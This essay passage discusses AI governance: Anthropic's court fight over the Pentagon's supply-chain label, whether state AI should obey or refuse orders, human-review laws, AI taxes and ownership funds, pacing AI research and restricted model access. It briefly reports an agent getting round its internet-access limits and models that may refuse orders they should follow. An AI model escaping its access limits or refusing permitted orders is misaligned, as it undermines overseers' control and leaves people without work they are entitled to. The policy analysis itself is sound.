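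Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. But an officer who relies on a supplier in wartime would understandably dislike hearing the supplier question how its product is used.

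### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the designations, which she had suspended in the spring. That designation relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that officials had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

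The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a threat.

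ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in the department's work, but does not bar other agencies from buying it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

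Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. According to the San Francisco court, only surveillance and autonomous warfare were still in dispute by the time the talks collapsed.

The refusal did not ruin Anthropic. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an April order in which the D.C. Circuit noted some evidence that the company had gained financially from refusing. In November, Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on military contracts would probably have signed.

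### Whose orders, and which refusals

The simplest answer is that AI working for the state should do whatever the state may lawfully order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic was outrageous, but he would also have rejected the company's terms. He compares them to a contract letting Elon Musk cut off the army's Starlink satellite service whenever Musk judged a war unauthorised.

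Relying on the word "lawful" is a problem because the government interprets the law first, sometimes in secret. After 2001 Congress let investigators demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used this power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, arguing that some might prove relevant, and a secret court approved the programme for years.

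Companies could set the limits instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to do. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. A company can write limits faster than a legislature can, but its executives are unelected, their successors can drop the limits, and the government can switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

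Patel likes Amodei's idea that each company would train its models on a different constitution, a document that sets out the model's values, and customers would pick the one they preferred. This would suit someone choosing an assistant to do their accounts, but it offers no protection against dangerous users, because a would-be dictator would pick the most obedient model.

A model could also act on its own principles, as some soldiers and officials have at important moments. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. Claude could refuse to take part, like a conscientious objector, but Anthropic doesn't want it to deceive the people overseeing it or resist when they correct it or shut it down. The best objection to letting models refuse is that developers don't know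 exactly which principles their training has produced, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so a model may refuse orders it should follow. Commanders also can't plan around principles that may change with the next version.

The September ruling makes this harder. The majority pointed out that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in ETV Bharat). If trained refusals can make a product a supply-chain risk, the department could exclude any model whose principles the department dislikes, no matter who wrote them.

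Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break certain important laws, and that governments in particular should use only agents designed this way. Soldiers must already refuse plainly illegal orders, but AI systems have no such general legal duty. The proposal answers much of the military's complaint, because a legislature would write the refusals, they would be the same for every supplier, and officers would know them in advance. It doesn't help where the law has gaps, as Amodei says it does on surveillance. It might be sensible for the law to set a short list of refusals and leave companies free to add more and the government free to buy elsewhere. Lin's ruling is compatible with that, but the D.C. Circuit's makes it risky for a company to add its own refusals.

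### Decisions reserved for people

Even perfectly obedient AI might make decisions that people should make themselves. Since 2018, European data protection law has generally forbidden purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2026, California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. Under another California law, in force since 2025, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional makes that decision.

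Such laws can result in a person signing off on decisions without reviewing them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with a computer's help, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Courts can examine whether a person's involvement was meaningful. That same year an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than a formality.

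Legislators could require a minimum amount of human work. If a manager had to spend half an hour reviewing the evidence before each dismissal, one manager could dismiss at most 16 people in an eight-hour day. An employer that wanted to fire thousands would need many managers, some of whom might object. The rule would make even justified dismissals slower and more expensive, and a tired manager may judge worse than a well-tested system.

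Governments also need such limits when they deal with citizens. From 2015 Australia's government calculated welfare debts automatically, by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have cheated. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies by hand. Hand checks would have caught many errors and reduced the number of victims, although human involvement did not guarantee a lawful result, since people chose the bad formula.

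The existing rules on military force are vague. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on all automatic fire would go too far, because ships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react.

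Amodei worries about armies that need only a few human operators, and requiring one person to approve every shot would not solve that problem. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a better precedent. The two officers in an American missile crew have to turn their keys together, so neither can launch alone. A legislature could similarly require several officials who don't report to one another to approve any use of armed drones inside the country. A government planning a coup might ignore the law, but more people would see it do so.

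None of these rules protects jobs. A manager in California can give all of a department's work to AI and then personally decide, after careful thought, to dismiss everyone in it.

### Who gets paid for the machines' work

If AI does more of the work and people earn less of the income, governments can tax AI or give people part ownership of it. Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that AI companies might pay about 3 per cent of their revenue to the government, which would redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, that comes to $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. Such a tax would matter only if AI companies collected a large part of what the economy now pays in wages.

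A tax on computing power would be easier to calculate, but it would apply equally to chips used to find new drugs and chips used to replace clerks, and companies could avoid it by running their models in another country. A tax on profits would spare uses of AI that barely cover their costs. But companies are good at moving profits to low-tax countries, and those that spend everything on new data centres may report no profit.

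Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a form of universal ownership in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute both to every adult. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and allowed for the tax to reduce their value by 15 per cent.

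Yearly payment = 2.5% × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 ÷ 250 million adults ≈ $13,600

Altman rounds this to $13,500. That is less than a full-time worker earns on the federal minimum wage, but a couple would receive $27,000 without either of them working. If companies pay the tax by handing over 2.5 per cent of their shares every year, the original owners keep only half after about 27 years. Supporters may see this as the purpose of the scheme, but investors would have a strong reason to move their companies abroad. Altman sells the technology, so he has an interest in showing that people can live well with it.

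His fund would also pay only Americans. If American AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines would lose the wages and have no claim on the shares. A poor country can hardly tax a company that has no staff or data centres there, except by taxing what its own citizens buy.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil was cheap, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the dividend depends on the yearly budget. Giving people their own AI shares would avoid that danger, but they might sell them cheaply. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many sold them for little to people who became very rich. A law could forbid people to sell their AI shares, but then they would again depend on the government, this time not to change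 the law.

### How fast AI may work on AI

Controlling the pace of AI development has few precedents, because no earlier technology did research on its own successors. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the issue in July 2026. In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

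OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Later in September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, the company said it would also pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop after an incident, but neither they nor the promise to admit evaluators limits how much research AI may do when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

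Coordination is the hardest of Amodei's steps for companies to take without the government. Each company would fear that a rival was secretly going faster, and an agreement to slow down may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from jointly restricting output. Companies would probably need the government's permission, which the Trump administration shows no wish to give. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

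Patel accepts that safety measures that slow a company down are of little use unless its competitors adopt them too. But he opposes the kind of regulator Anthropic has called for, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever officials want. A president could call a model dangerously autonomous because it refused to spy on his opponents. The supply-chain case supports this objection, since officials used laws about sabotage against a company after a contract dispute with it.

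Pacing rules based on things officials can count would give them less room to punish critics than rules whose wording is open to interpretation. A law might cap the share of a company's chips that AI agents can use for AI research, or require a set number of hours of human review for each large experiment. Companies could probably find ways around any particular number, and a slower pace would also delay any benefits from better models.

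### Trusted holders

Nonproliferation is in tension with most of these rules. Anthropic restricts its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which is very good at finding security flaws, to organisations it has vetted. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that eligible cybersecurity teams in the American public sector can now use the model on a cloud service for government work. Restricting access is sensible if criminals could use the model to break into hospitals.

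But those who pass the vetting get an extra workforce. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that in an earlier trial of Mythos, one of its analysts reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Some participants in that trial together reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026, though the firms counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been fixed. Even so, a contractor with access could underbid one without it, and a government with access could outwork the journalists and lawyers who monitor it.

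Restriction also makes it easier for a government to pressure suppliers. Patel notes that three leading companies are a clear target, and that a president can delay permits for their power stations or pressure their partners. He doesn't think more suppliers would help against surveillance, though, since the government could pick a compliant one. With many suppliers, people would at least have their own AI for other purposes.

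The conflict is narrower if the restrictions apply only to particular abilities. A developer could withhold the ability to attack networks or design pathogens from most customers while selling the same model's help with accounting and law to everyone. It could also share the results of restricted work, so that a small hospital received the repair for a software flaw without access to the model that found it. Restricting by ability works less well as models become more general, because the same skill can find flaws to repair or to exploit. Someone would also still have to decide which customers to trust, and a developer would have a commercial interest in that decision and a government a political one.

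### Waiting for the evidence

Many economists would postpone at least the rules about income. AI has not caused widespread job losses, though young people in the most exposed occupations are doing worse than their peers. CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* argues for early action but concedes that European data in 2025 showed no large disruption. EU unemployment was 5.8 per cent, down from 6 per cent a year earlier, and youth unemployment had also fallen. The paper also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI can take over only about 5 per cent of jobs.

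Those who would wait before making new rules can point to an earlier false alarm. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between work and income and urging the government to guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment then fell from about 5 per cent that year to 3.5 per cent in 1969, partly because of the Vietnam War. A permanent tax on automation in 1964 would have slowed a technology that created more work than it destroyed. Those who favour waiting can also argue that nobody yet knows which workers will need help, and that unemployment insurance already supports people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

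CFG replies that national statistics lag behind what happens in companies, so a government that waits for them may act too late. It wants the EU to test its institutions against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. The test would examine whether benefit offices could cope if finance, administration and professional services all shed staff at once, and whether tax revenue would hold up if profits soared while employment fell. Running it would cost little and would not commit anyone to a tax.

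The argument for waiting is fairly good for taxes and ownership funds, because a legislature can introduce them later as long as voters still have the power to insist on them. It is much weaker for rules on obedience and the use of force. The evidence of harm might be a coup, and a government that already had a fully obedient robot army would have little reason to accept limits on it.

To protect incomes, legislators could pass a law now that takes effect only if certain economic indicators reach set levels. Unemployment insurance in the United States works similarly, paying benefits for longer in a state once its unemployment rate passes a threshold. The overall unemployment rate would respond too late to be a good trigger for the new law. Labour's share of national income, or employment among people in their twenties in occupations exposed to AI, would respond sooner. Business cycles also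 affect these indicators, so the law would have to require a fall that lasted through a recovery. Some people would lose their livelihoods while officials waited to confirm that it had.
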